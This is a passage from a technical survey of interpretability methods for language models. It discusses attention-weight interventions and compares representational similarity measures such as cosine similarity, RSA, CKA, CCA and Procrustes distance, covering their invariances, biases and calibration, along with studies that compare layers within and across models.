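A high win rate shows that the highlighted tokens preserve the prediction better than random ones do, but not that they are necessary or that the model used them through the heads with the high weights. The averaging may also hide useful information in single heads. Jin and colleagues' best-path scores suggest that combining the weights differently can help.

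#### Raising the weights directly

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, changed the attention weights inside running language models. They suspected that function words (articles, prepositions and punctuation marks) help to carry context forward, so they added a constant $\delta$ to the attention score of every such token, in all heads and layers:

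$$A'_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij} + \delta f_j}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im} + \delta f_m}}$$

where $f_j$ is 1 for a function word and 0 otherwise. With $\delta = 2$, the exponentiated score grows by a factor of about 7.4. If token 2 in the toy case were a comma, its weight would rise from 0.1 to 0.45.

In the real models, the average weight on function words five tokens back rose by only 16% to 24%, for instance from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. The benefit was negligible. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement at any distance. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances but got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, for a net effect of about zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 points.

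This is a small experiment. The largest model had 3.2 billion parameters, and each of the two LLaMA models had only two runs. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, so it may not have occurred at the longer distances they tested. Their bias was also the same in every head, including heads for which function words were irrelevant.

They conclude that average attention mostly describes a model's processing without driving it, and that function words contribute through their hidden states and not through the attention they receive. The second claim goes too far, because a token's hidden state can affect a later position only if some head attends to it. A more cautious reading is that giving these tokens extra attention everywhere didn't help. Some predictions could still have improved while others got worse, leaving the average benefit near zero.

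Their other evidence is weaker. They compared how well models retrieved one of four facts from earlier in a text, and argued that how much attention a model lost over distance didn't predict its success. But at 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B had lost less of its attention than LLaMA-3.2-1B (82% against 90%) and retrieved the fact more often (84% against 58.5%), as one would expect if attention mattered.

#### What the weights can still support

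Attention weights can be useful if they are first calibrated against real changes to the input. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) treats each head's weights as a separate predictor of token influence. The method removes random sets of tokens from training examples, measures how the model's output changes, and learns how much to rely on each head. On new texts, it estimated token influence about as reliably as methods that must remove tokens from every new text, even where a plain average over heads was quite inaccurate. The weights therefore contain information about influence, but interventions were needed to learn which heads to rely on.

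An attention weight, whether high or low, doesn't by itself establish whether a prediction depended on the word at that position. This claim has held up, but it is narrower than the title "Attention is not Explanation". For a given model and kind of text, the weights may still be a good guide to which words the predictions depend on, but showing this requires changing the inputs or the model's internal values, preferably in more than one way.

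## Layer activations as a state space, and how similarity is measured

Attention weights don't include the vectors that a transformer moves and changes, so finding out what a layer did to its information also requires examining the hidden states. Single coordinates are hard to compare between layers, so most methods compare how each layer positions the same inputs relative to one another. These methods differ in which changes they ignore, which matters because two layers can get an almost perfect similarity score even though the later one has lost the only distinction needed for a prediction.

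### Points, paths and arrangements

A hidden state with $d$ numbers is a point in a $d$-dimensional space, called the layer's state space. (This is unrelated to the state space model architecture.) To study many inputs at once, a researcher picks one token position in each of $n$ inputs and stacks the hidden states at those positions into an activation matrix $X$, with one row per input and one column per coordinate. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde et al., 2023) reviews dozens of measures that compare two such matrices. The rows of both matrices must correspond to the same inputs in the same order, but most measures allow different numbers of columns.

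Three objects in this space are easy to confuse. A token's path is the series of points it occupies from its embedding to the last layer. Fernando and Guitchounts followed such paths in Llama. An arrangement of inputs is the set of points that many inputs occupy after a given layer, such as the states at "cabinet" in 1,000 different sentences. An arrangement of tokens is the set of points that the tokens of a single sequence occupy after a given layer, such as the states at "The", "keys", "to", "the" and "cabinet" after layer 10. Attention moves information between the tokens of a sequence, but not between separate inputs.

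The path an input takes through the layers can change independently of the distances between inputs. If a layer adds the same large vector to every state, each one moves far, but the distances between them stay the same. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) separately measured how similar a word's states are across different sentences and how similar the states of words in one sentence are to their average. A word's state could depend heavily on context whether the model draws the words in a sentence together or keeps them apart, and only the second measurement distinguishes these cases.

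A small example is enough to compare the measures. Four inputs lie at (0,0), (0,1), (3,0) and (3,1) after an early layer. A later layer sets the second coordinate to zero, so they move to (0,0), (0,0), (3,0) and (3,0). Suppose the second coordinate recorded whether the subject of a sentence was plural. Each singular input now has the same state as a plural one, so nothing computed from these states alone can distinguish singular from plural.

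### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, whatever their lengths. It can compare a token's state at one layer of a transformer with its state at an earlier layer, since the residual stream gives both the same coordinates. For example, if a state moves from (3,1) to (3,0), the cosine similarity between the two is 0.95.

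Now suppose the later layer instead rotates all four points by 90 degrees about the origin and doubles their distances from it. The point (3,1) moves to (−2,6), and the cosine between its old and new positions is 0. Yet the arrangement is the same apart from its size and orientation, and the cosine between any two inputs within the layer is unchanged. A low cosine along a path therefore doesn't imply that the layer reorganised its inputs.

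### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in neuroscience in 2008, compares distances instead of vectors. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe a distance matrix as capturing which distinctions between inputs a representation emphasises. RSA has three steps:

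1. Compute the distance between every pair of inputs in each layer.
2. List each layer's $n(n-1)/2$ distances in the same order.
3. Correlate the two lists.

In the early layer, the six distances in the example are 1, 3, 3.16, 3.16, 3 and 1. After the deletion, they are 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 0. The Pearson correlation between the two sets, which uses the distances themselves, is 0.998. The Spearman correlation, which uses only their ranks, is 0.87. The Spearman correlation is lower because the deletion makes the distances of 3 and 3.16 equal, and ranks don't reflect how small that difference was.

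With Euclidean distance, RSA is unaffected by rotation, uniform scaling or a constant shift. Other distances give it different properties. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used the correlation between two inputs' activation vectors, which depends on the average of each vector's coordinates. Rotation changes that average, so their version of RSA can show a difference between two layers that are rotated copies of each other.

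### Centred kernel alignment

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares inner products between inputs. The first step is to centre each matrix by subtracting every column's mean. For centred matrices $X$ and $Y$, the score is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F\, \lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for neural networks. The numerator sums squared products between the coordinates of the two layers, but it also equals the sum, over all pairs of inputs, of the pair's inner product in one layer times its inner product in the other. CKA can therefore compare arrangements without matching any coordinates.

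In the example, centring puts the early points at (±1.5, ±0.5), so $X^{\top}X$ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The later layer has only the 9. The score is

$$\frac{81}{\sqrt{82} \times 9} = 0.994$$

The deleted coordinate held 10% of the variance but contributes only 1 part in 82 under the square root. Kornblith and colleagues show where this comes from by rewriting CKA in terms of each layer's principal directions:

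$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i\, \mu_j\, (u_i \cdot w_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}$$

Here $u_i$ is a unit vector that gives the inputs' relative positions along one principal direction of $X$, and $\lambda_i$ is proportional to the variance in that direction. The vectors $w_j$ and numbers $\mu_j$ are defined the same way for $Y$. Agreement between a direction in $X$ and one in $Y$ is weighted by the variance of each, so a distinction between inputs that accounts for little variance can disappear while barely changing the similarity score.

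CKA stays the same when activations are rotated, uniformly scaled or shifted. One form of RSA is equivalent to CKA, because squared Euclidean distances, once centred by row and column, contain the same information as centred inner products (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026, *Centered Kernel Distance*).

### Canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) ignores much more. It chooses a weighted sum of coordinates in each layer so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across inputs:

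$$\rho_1 = \max_{a,\,b}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xa,\, Yb)$$

Canonical correlation analysis then finds another pair of weighted sums, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and repeats until the smaller layer has no directions left. The usual score is the average of the correlations $\rho_i$ or of their squares. Applying an invertible linear map to either layer doesn't change this score, because different weights can undo the map. This seems reasonable for networks, since the next linear layer could undo the map too. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) wanted this invariance in *SVCCA* so that they could compare different layers and networks.

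Kornblith and colleagues objected that the amount of variance along a direction matters. Training by gradient descent depends on it, and networks trained from different starting points develop similar high-variance directions. They also proved that if a layer has at least as many coordinates as there are inputs, any measure that is unchanged by all invertible linear maps gives the same score for every full-rank matrix. This is a serious problem for language models because with 1,000 texts and 4,096 coordinates, every canonical correlation in CCA between any two layers would normally be 1.

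Two variants of CCA reduce this problem by taking variance into account. SVCCA keeps only enough principal components to explain a set share of each layer's variance, usually 99%, and then applies CCA. In the example, this keeps both early coordinates. If the second coordinate had separated the inputs by 0.3 instead of 1, the first would have explained 99.01% of the variance, and SVCCA would have discarded the plural information before the comparison.

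Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which Morcos (2018) introduced in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, keeps all the directions but gives more weight to those that account for more of the original activations:

$$\mathrm{PWCCA} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\, \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j \lvert h_i \cdot x_j \rvert$$

where $h_i$ is the $i$-th weighted sum, scaled to length 1, and $x_j$ is a column of $X$. The weights come from only one of the two layers, so swapping the layers can change the score. They also depend on the individual coordinates, so PWCCA doesn't fully ignore rotation.

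After the deletion, only one direction in the later layer still varies, and its correlation with the early layer is 1. Mean CCA is therefore 1 if the calculation drops the empty coordinate, and 0.5 if it counts that coordinate as a correlation of 0. Under the same two choices, PWCCA weighted by the early layer is 1 or 0.75. Linear regression shows the loss more clearly. The early layer predicts the later one perfectly, but the later layer predicts only 90% of the early layer's variance, because it recovers all of the first coordinate and none of the second.

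Kornblith and colleagues also tested the measures on ten image classifiers, which they trained with the same ten-layer design from different random starting points. They used each measure to match the layers of one network to those of another. Linear CKA found the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, the better version of SVCCA 15.1% and PWCCA 11.1%. The gap was much smaller for transformers, where all the measures did reasonably well and mean squared CCA was among the best. The test assumes that corresponding layers should be the most similar, so it doesn't show that a measure detects what a layer has lost.

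### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one arrangement to fit the other as closely as possible, then measures the remaining distance:

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{Q^{\top}Q = I} \lVert XQ - Y \rVert_F = \sqrt{\lVert X \rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y \rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert X^{\top}Y \rVert_*}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The deletion moves each of the four centred points by 0.5, so the distance is $\sqrt{10 + 9 - 18} = 1$. Rotating and doubling gives $\sqrt{10 + 40 - 40} = 3.16$, because the measure ignores rotation but not scale. Researchers who want to ignore size as well first divide each matrix by its norm, which changes the two distances to 0.32 and 0. The measure ignores shifts only if they also centre the data.

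### The same inputs under every measure

Suppose a layer multiplies the second coordinate by 9, an invertible change that moves the points to (0,0), (0,9), (3,0) and (3,9). A linear readout can still recover every distinction, and the plural information is even more prominent.

| Measure | Second coordinate deleted | Rotated and doubled | Second coordinate multiplied by 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of (3,1) with its new state | 0.95 | 0 | 0.60 |
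| RSA, Pearson | 0.998 | 1 | −0.38 |
| RSA, Spearman | 0.87 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Mean CCA | 1 or 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.994 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Procrustes distance, centred and normalised | 0.32 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Can the plural label still be read? | No | Yes | Yes |

CKA is close to 1 for the change that destroys the label and falls to 0.22 for one that destroys nothing. This is not a flaw in the formula, which correctly reports how well the layers agree on inner products. It does mean that a high score is poor evidence that a later layer kept a particular piece of information. Each measure answers a different question:

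| Measure | Ignores rotation | Ignores uniform scaling | Ignores any invertible linear map | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine along a path | No | Yes | No | Does this state still point the same way? |
| RSA with Euclidean distance | Yes | Yes | No | Are the same pairs of inputs far apart? |
| Mean CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Can linear maps match the two layers' directions? |
| SVCCA | Yes | Yes | No | Can linear maps match the directions with most of the variance? |
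| PWCCA | No | Yes | No | Can they match the directions that one layer uses most? |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No | Do the layers agree on inner products, mainly in high-variance directions? |
| Procrustes, centred and normalised | Yes | Yes | No | How far apart are the points after the best rotation? |

### A shared direction inflates cosine similarity

Cosine similarity depends on where the origin is. The points (0,1) and (3,0) have a cosine of 0, but adding (10,10) to both raises it to 0.98 without changing the distance between them. Activations in language models show a similar effect. Ethayarajh found that in GPT-2, two randomly chosen words had an average cosine of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. This uneven spread of directions is called anisotropy.

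A raw cosine can therefore be badly misleading. Suppose a word's states in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95. If random words average 0, the word hardly changes with context. If they average 0.99, its states differ from one another more than those of unrelated words do. Ethayarajh's remedy is to subtract the average for random pairs in the same layer:

$$\mathrm{SelfSim}^{*}(w) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j \ne k} \cos(x_j, x_k) - \mathbb{E}_{u,v}\big[\cos(u,v)\big]$$

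where $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the states of word $w$ in $n$ contexts and $u$ and $v$ are the states of random words. This corrects the overall level, but it can't change which pairs within a layer appear most similar, because it subtracts the same number from all of them.

### A few coordinates can dominate

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced most of this anisotropy to a handful of coordinates. A cosine is a sum over coordinates, so they could calculate how much each one contributes:

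$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

They did this for 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia in four models whose activations have 768 coordinates. One coordinate contributed 88% of the average cosine in layer 11 of BERT, and one contributed 99.6% in layer 11 of XLNet. When they removed the largest coordinate from BERT's layer 11, the new cosines explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones. So these coordinates also determined which pairs seemed similar.

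The dominant coordinates responded strongly to full stops and to the first position, much like the massive activations behind attention sinks. Setting them to zero in the last layer hardly changed the predictions of GPT-2 or XLNet, so a coordinate's share of the cosine similarity is a poor guide to its importance at that point in the model. Sun and colleagues made LLaMA2-7B collapse by zeroing its massive activations at layer 2, but most of the later layers then had to work without them.

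Timkey and van Schijndel compared several corrections by checking how well the similarities matched people's judgements about pairs of words. Standardisation worked best overall. It subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so all coordinates have the same variance. Subtracting only the mean helped in most models but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates also vary a lot. Removing the mean and the top few principal components usually worked too, though the result depended heavily on how many components they removed. Replacing each vector's values with their ranks improved the match in every layer of every model and needs no statistics from other texts, but it was often less effective than standardisation.

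Centring protects CKA and RSA from a constant shift but not from coordinates with huge variance. Suppose each point in the four-input example has a third coordinate that is 100 for one input and 0 for the rest in both layers. CKA then rounds to 1.000 even if the later layer shuffles the other two coordinates among the inputs. A single first token in a sample of ordinary tokens could have this effect, so it is safer to analyse first tokens separately. Standardising also helps, but small coordinates then count as much as large ones, and the result depends on which axes the researcher standardised.

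### Too few inputs, too many dimensions

CKA can be high even for unrelated data. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, cite an approximation for two independent random matrices with $n$ inputs and $p_1$ and $p_2$ coordinates:

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{p_1 p_2}{\sqrt{\big(p_1^2 + (n+1)p_1\big)\big(p_2^2 + (n+1)p_2\big)}}$$

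If both representations have 4,096 coordinates, the chance level is 0.98 for 100 inputs, 0.80 for 1,000 and 0.29 for 10,000. Real hidden states concentrate their variance in fewer directions, so their chance level is probably lower, but it still isn't zero.

Xiong and colleagues explain that the bias arises partly because the calculation compares each input with itself. These self-comparisons fill the diagonal of the matrix of inner products with large positive numbers, on which any two representations agree. The standard correction sets the diagonals to zero and adjusts the centring. With $\tilde{K}$ and $\tilde{L}$ for the two altered matrices and $\mathbf{1}$ for a column of ones, it replaces each of the three terms in CKA with

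$$\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde{K}\tilde{L}) + \frac{(\mathbf{1}^{\top}\tilde{K}\mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^{\top}\tilde{L}\mathbf{1})}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf{1}^{\top}\tilde{K}\tilde{L}\mathbf{1}\right]$$

Murphy and colleagues tested the correction by comparing two image classifiers with recordings of human brain activity. Uncorrected CKA gave high scores even when they shuffled the brain data so that it no longer matched the images. Corrected CKA was about zero for shuffled and random data, and slightly positive for correctly matched brain scans. Uncorrected scores can even move in the wrong direction. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding noise to averaged token states raised the scores. For the four-input example, corrected CKA is 0.995, so sampling bias doesn't explain why the measure didn't detect the deleted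 coordinate.

The correction removes the bias from each term but not from their ratio, and Xiong and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. They study a squared distance built from the same terms, which does have one:

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2 = \langle \bar{k}, \bar{k}\rangle + \langle \bar{h}, \bar{h}\rangle - 2\langle \bar{k}, \bar{h}\rangle$$

where $\bar{k}$ and $\bar{h}$ are the two layers' centred inner products. This distance doesn't ignore scale. Calculated directly from the four points, its square is 0.016 for the deletion and 11.5 for rotating and doubling, so comparisons between layers would depend heavily on how much the residual stream grows.

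Missing coordinates cause the opposite error, making similarity scores too low. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) shows this for CCA and CKA when only some of a brain region's neurons are recorded, and *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) gives a correction for CKA. A transformer's coordinates are all available, so this matters mainly when someone keeps only a sample of them to save memory.

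#### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a remedy that works for any measure. It shuffles the rows of one matrix many times, recomputes the score each time, and finds a threshold $\tau$ that few of the shuffled scores exceed. A measure with a maximum of 1 then becomes

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau}\right)$$

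In the four-input example, 8 of the 24 ways to reorder the later layer's rows give the original CKA of 0.994, 8 give 0.11 and 8 give 0. A random pairing would therefore match the observed score a third of the time, so four inputs are far too few to establish any relationship.

Searching for the best match between layers adds another bias. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs of layers, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores will usually be well above their average. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by repeating the search after every shuffle and keeping the highest score each time. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same procedure and applies each shuffle to every layer of the second model.

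Measures that compare only each input's $k$ nearest neighbours have a much lower chance level, $k/(n-1)$, which doesn't depend on the number of coordinates. For 10 neighbours and 1,000 inputs, it is about 1%.

For two layers of the same model, a calibrated score above zero is a weak result, because shuffling only tests whether the layers are related at all, and the residual stream makes that almost certain. A stricter baseline would be an untrained model with the same architecture, which shows how much similarity the architecture produces by itself.

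### Which inputs, and which tokens

All of these measures are computed on a chosen set of inputs, and that choice can matter more than the choice of measure. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, tested this with vowels, whose acoustic arrangement is known independently of any model. They compared that arrangement with 27 representations of speech in 15 languages. RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance ranked the representations in similar orders, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, though excluding the untrained and other control models lowered these to between 0.78 and 0.91.

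The choice of vowels had a larger effect on the scores. In English, the gap between pre-trained models and simple acoustic features was about 0.05, but two random sets of five vowel categories gave gaps that differed by 0.146 on average. Merging 28 categories into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 and those of the six strongest by only 0.03, so coarse categories made weak representations look better. The number of categories had no measurable effect on the gap. These effects may differ in size for text, but the choice of inputs still matters, because a comparison can detect only distinctions that vary among them. If every sentence in a sample has a plural subject, no measure can show whether a layer kept or deleted that information.

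Comparing activations in a language model also requires choosing a token position. The last position is the natural choice for studying next-token prediction, but if some prompts end in a word and others in a question mark, the largest distances may reflect punctuation. Averaging over tokens reduces this problem but hides which position held the information. The first position is useless if every prompt begins with the same marker, because under a causal mask its state is identical for every prompt at every layer. Centring then leaves only zeros, and CKA is undefined.

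Pooling the tokens from all texts gives a much larger sample, but tokens from the same text are not independent because they share context. Ten thousand tokens from 20 texts may provide little more evidence than the 20 texts would. Shuffling individual tokens also breaks up the relationships within each text, which could make the estimated chance level too low. Taking one token per text is safer, as is shuffling whole texts if they have the same length.

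## What comparisons between layers have found

To study a whole model, researchers usually compute a similarity score for every pair of layers and display the scores as a heatmap. The heatmap can suggest where a model reorganises its inputs and where it leaves them mostly unchanged. But the residual stream produces much of the pattern by itself, so the most convincing findings come from studies that also used a baseline or changed the model.

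### Reading a similarity matrix

Each row and each column of the matrix stands for a layer. An invented example for a model with four layers is

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 & 0.4 & 0.3 \\ 0.9 & 1 & 0.5 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.5 & 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.3 & 0.4 & 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal compares each layer with itself, so its scores are always 1. Layers 1 and 2 form one block of high similarity and layers 3 and 4 form another, which suggests that the model reorganises its inputs most between layers 2 and 3. If the model changed them gradually, the scores would fall smoothly away from the diagonal.

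Comparing two different models gives a rectangular grid of similarity scores, in which no entry has to be 1. A bright line from corner to corner means that layers at the same relative depth, such as layer 8 of 16 and layer 40 of 80, are similar.

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) used CKA matrices to compare image classifiers. In the matrices for ResNets, which are convolutional networks, the lower and higher layers formed separate blocks. Vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens, had much higher similarity between lower and higher layers.

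### What the residual stream produces by itself

Suppose a token's embedding and every layer's update have length 1, and all of them are at right angles to one another. The cosine similarity between the states after layers $i$ and $j$, with $i < j$, is then

$$\cos\big(x^{(i)}, x^{(j)}\big) = \sqrt{\frac{i+1}{j+1}}$$

This gives 0.95 for layers 9 and 10, 0.98 for layers 19 and 20, and 0.31 for layers 1 and 20. The heatmap would have a bright diagonal that widened with depth, even though the layers' updates were unrelated to each other.

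Raghu and colleagues tested the effect of the residual stream by training vision transformers without the residual connection in one block. The layers before that block had very little similarity to the layers after it. Removing the connection from a block in the middle of the model lowered performance by only 4%, so the model didn't need the high similarity to classify images reasonably well.

One remedy is to compare the updates $\delta_\ell = x^{(\ell)} - x^{(\ell-1)}$ instead of the states. In the example above, the updates have a cosine similarity of 0, which correctly indicates that they are unrelated. Another remedy is to repeat the comparison in an untrained model. Wu, Belinkov and colleagues did this for GPT-2 and XLNet in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (2020) and found high CKA between the layers of each untrained model too.

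An untrained baseline also matters when researchers compare inputs within a layer. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed sequences of random vectors to an untrained 12-layer GPT-2 model. The final states of different sequences had an average cosine similarity of 0.46. The similarity was 0.25 when the model had only feed-forward blocks and about 0 when it had only attention.

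Li and colleagues trace this to the feed-forward block's nonlinear function, which treats positive and negative numbers differently and so pushes all inputs in a shared direction. Attention then averages over tokens, which cancels their differences but keeps the shared part. In a simplified model with uniform attention over $T$ tokens, one feed-forward block followed by attention gives an expected cosine similarity of

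$$\frac{T}{T + \pi - 1}$$

or 0.98 for 128 tokens. If the inputs to a trained model seem to converge with depth, some of that may therefore have been there before training. Centring would remove the part that comes from a constant direction.

#### Trajectories in Llama

Given these baselines, the high and rising correlations that Fernando and Guitchounts found between successive values of the same coordinate in Llama 3.1 8B are not surprising. Unrelated updates of equal size would produce correlations of 0.82 by the second update and 0.99 by the last of the 64 states. The actual updates also got longer, most steeply in the last third of the model, but the stream was growing too, so a longer update could still change its direction less.

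Fernando and Guitchounts also plotted each coordinate against its rate of change over the layers. Coordinates circled an average of 10.74 times in this plot, compared with about zero when they shuffled the layers. But any quantity that rises and falls will circle in such a plot, because it moves right when its rate of change is positive and left when that rate is negative. A random walk with steps of the same size would be a more informative control than shuffling.

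Their estimate of mutual information, which measures both linear and nonlinear statistical dependence, fell sharply in the early layers while the linear correlations rose. They suggest that the model transforms its representations in those layers. However, their formula sums probability densities without multiplying by the size of each cell, so the estimate could fall simply because activations grow, and activations did grow over the same layers.

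They also moved the state to other points in a plane defined by two principal components. States moved at layers 7, 15 and 23 stayed closer to the normal path than states moved at the first or last layer, which they interpret as self-correction. This test is fairly weak because it used one prompt, each replacement discarded everything outside the two components, and they measured the path but not the prediction. The paper is also inconsistent, placing the strongest recovery in the middle layers in the results section and in the lower layers in the discussion.

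### How much tokens change and influence one another

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, used representational similarity to study how much each layer changes a token and which tokens influence others. They trained transformers with six layers and 512 coordinates on three tasks: translating a sentence, predicting the next word, and filling in masked words. They used the same data, architecture and starting parameters for each task. For translation, they analysed only the encoder, which processes the source sentence.

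"The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer" compared layers using projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA) on all tokens in 5,000 sentences. Models trained on different tasks differed far more than models trained on the same task from different random initializations. The translation and masked-word models were closer to each other than to the next-word model, perhaps because both can use context on either side of a token and both need to retain information about the current word.

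#### Change

In the translation model, each layer changed the tokens less than the one before it. The next-word and masked-word models had no such steady decline. Frequent words changed more than rare ones in the translation and next-word models, although in the next-word model the difference faded toward the top layers. In the masked-word model, rare words changed more in the upper layers.

Voita and colleagues used two further measurements to find what information a token gained or lost between layers, which a distance between layers can't show. First, they grouped 5 million hidden states of common words into 10,000 clusters and estimated how much a state's cluster revealed about the input word. This information declined through the layers of the next-word model and declined less in the translation model. In the masked-word model, it declined and then recovered in the top two layers, where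 the model has to reproduce the word.

Second, they checked whether a state's nearest neighbours shared its word, position or surrounding words. The results for word identity closely matched the cluster estimates. In the next-word model, the previous word became less important with depth, while the next word became more important. These measurements support their account, at least for small models, that a model first gathers context and then builds a prediction. The pattern held across two language pairs and several sizes of training set.

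#### Influence

One study measured a token's influence by preventing all other tokens from attending to it at one layer, then comparing their states with and without this change. Rare words generally had more influence than frequent ones, especially in the first layer of the translation model and in every layer of the next-word model, but not in the lower layers of the masked-word model.

Voita and colleagues suspected that masking teaches a model not to rely too much on any one word. To test this, they retrained the translation and next-word models with 10% of the input words replaced at random, and the extreme influence of rare words disappeared.

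The influence results are stronger evidence than the distances between layers because they come from changing the model as it runs. However, blocking a token also shifts its attention weight to the other tokens, so the measured effect combines removing one token's contribution with increasing the others'. The effect is also measured on hidden states, which can change a lot without changing the prediction.

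### Matching layers across models

Comparisons across models avoid part of the residual confound because separately trained models don't share a residual stream. Wu and colleagues compared ELMo, BERT, GPT, GPT-2 and XLNet models with 3 to 24 layers. Individual coordinates rarely matched across models, but whole layers often had similar arrangements of inputs. In BERT-base and BERT-large, layers at the same relative depth were the most similar. Attention heads gave broadly similar results, though patterns across depth were harder to see.

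Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, extended this to 24 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model and, at each layer, found the 10 nearest neighbours of each text by comparing last-token states. They measured the similarity of two layers as the average share of these neighbours that the layers have in common, which would be about 0.5% by chance.

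For a text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared 7 of the 10 neighbours. Many of those texts ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared 6. Layers 10 and 30 of Llama had no neighbours in common, so the two models shared different neighbours at different depths.

In every pair of models, pairs of layers near the diagonal of the matrix were more similar than other pairs. An ordinary significance test would exaggerate the evidence because neighbouring layers are not independent. Wolfram and Schein therefore scrambled each matrix in blocks of five by five layers, which kept the resemblance between neighbours but removed the diagonal pattern. The largest p-value for any pair of models was 0.005.

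In a comparison of the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B with the 32-layer Mistral-7B, the early layers corresponded almost one to one, while many of Llama's middle layers corresponded to a few of Mistral's, so the match wasn't exactly proportional to depth. Similarity was about equally high at every depth, whereas Wu and colleagues had found more agreement in lower layers. The two studies used different measures and different generations of models, and it is hard to tell which of these explains the different results.

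With random strings of characters, the diagonal disappeared. Early and late layers all grouped strings by their last few characters, while middle layers grouped them differently from model to model. This suggests that the architecture alone doesn't produce the diagonal.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found a similar diagonal with another method. They trained a separate linear map from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to each layer of Qwen 2.5 14B. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth, so the researchers concluded that the larger model probably spreads the same kind of computation over more layers.

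Neither study tested this matching by swapping or removing layers. The matching could arise simply because the models start from the same words, end with similar predictions and change gradually in between. Two such models would probably match best at equal relative depth even if they took different steps.

### Middle layers and the use of depth

A layer's states can be useful for tasks the model wasn't trained on. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several models on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the final one, by an average of 2% to 16% depending on the model. The best layer was often near the middle.

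They also measured how widely the tokens of one text spread out at each layer. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between tokens, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

Entropy here measures how evenly a layer's states spread over different directions. It is 0 if all the states lie along one line and 0.69 if they spread equally over two directions. In the language model Pythia, entropy dropped in the middle layers, and the drop was larger in bigger models. BERT had no strong drop. Among five vision models, only the one that predicts image patches in order had such a drop, so Skean and colleagues attribute the drop to training a model to predict what comes next.

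The reported correlations between task performance and measures of compression such as entropy are strong, but they come from experiments that didn't remove or alter any layer, so it remains unclear whether compression makes the middle layers more useful. A single massive activation could also lower the entropy a great deal, because one very large vector would dominate the eigenvalues.

#### Skipping layers

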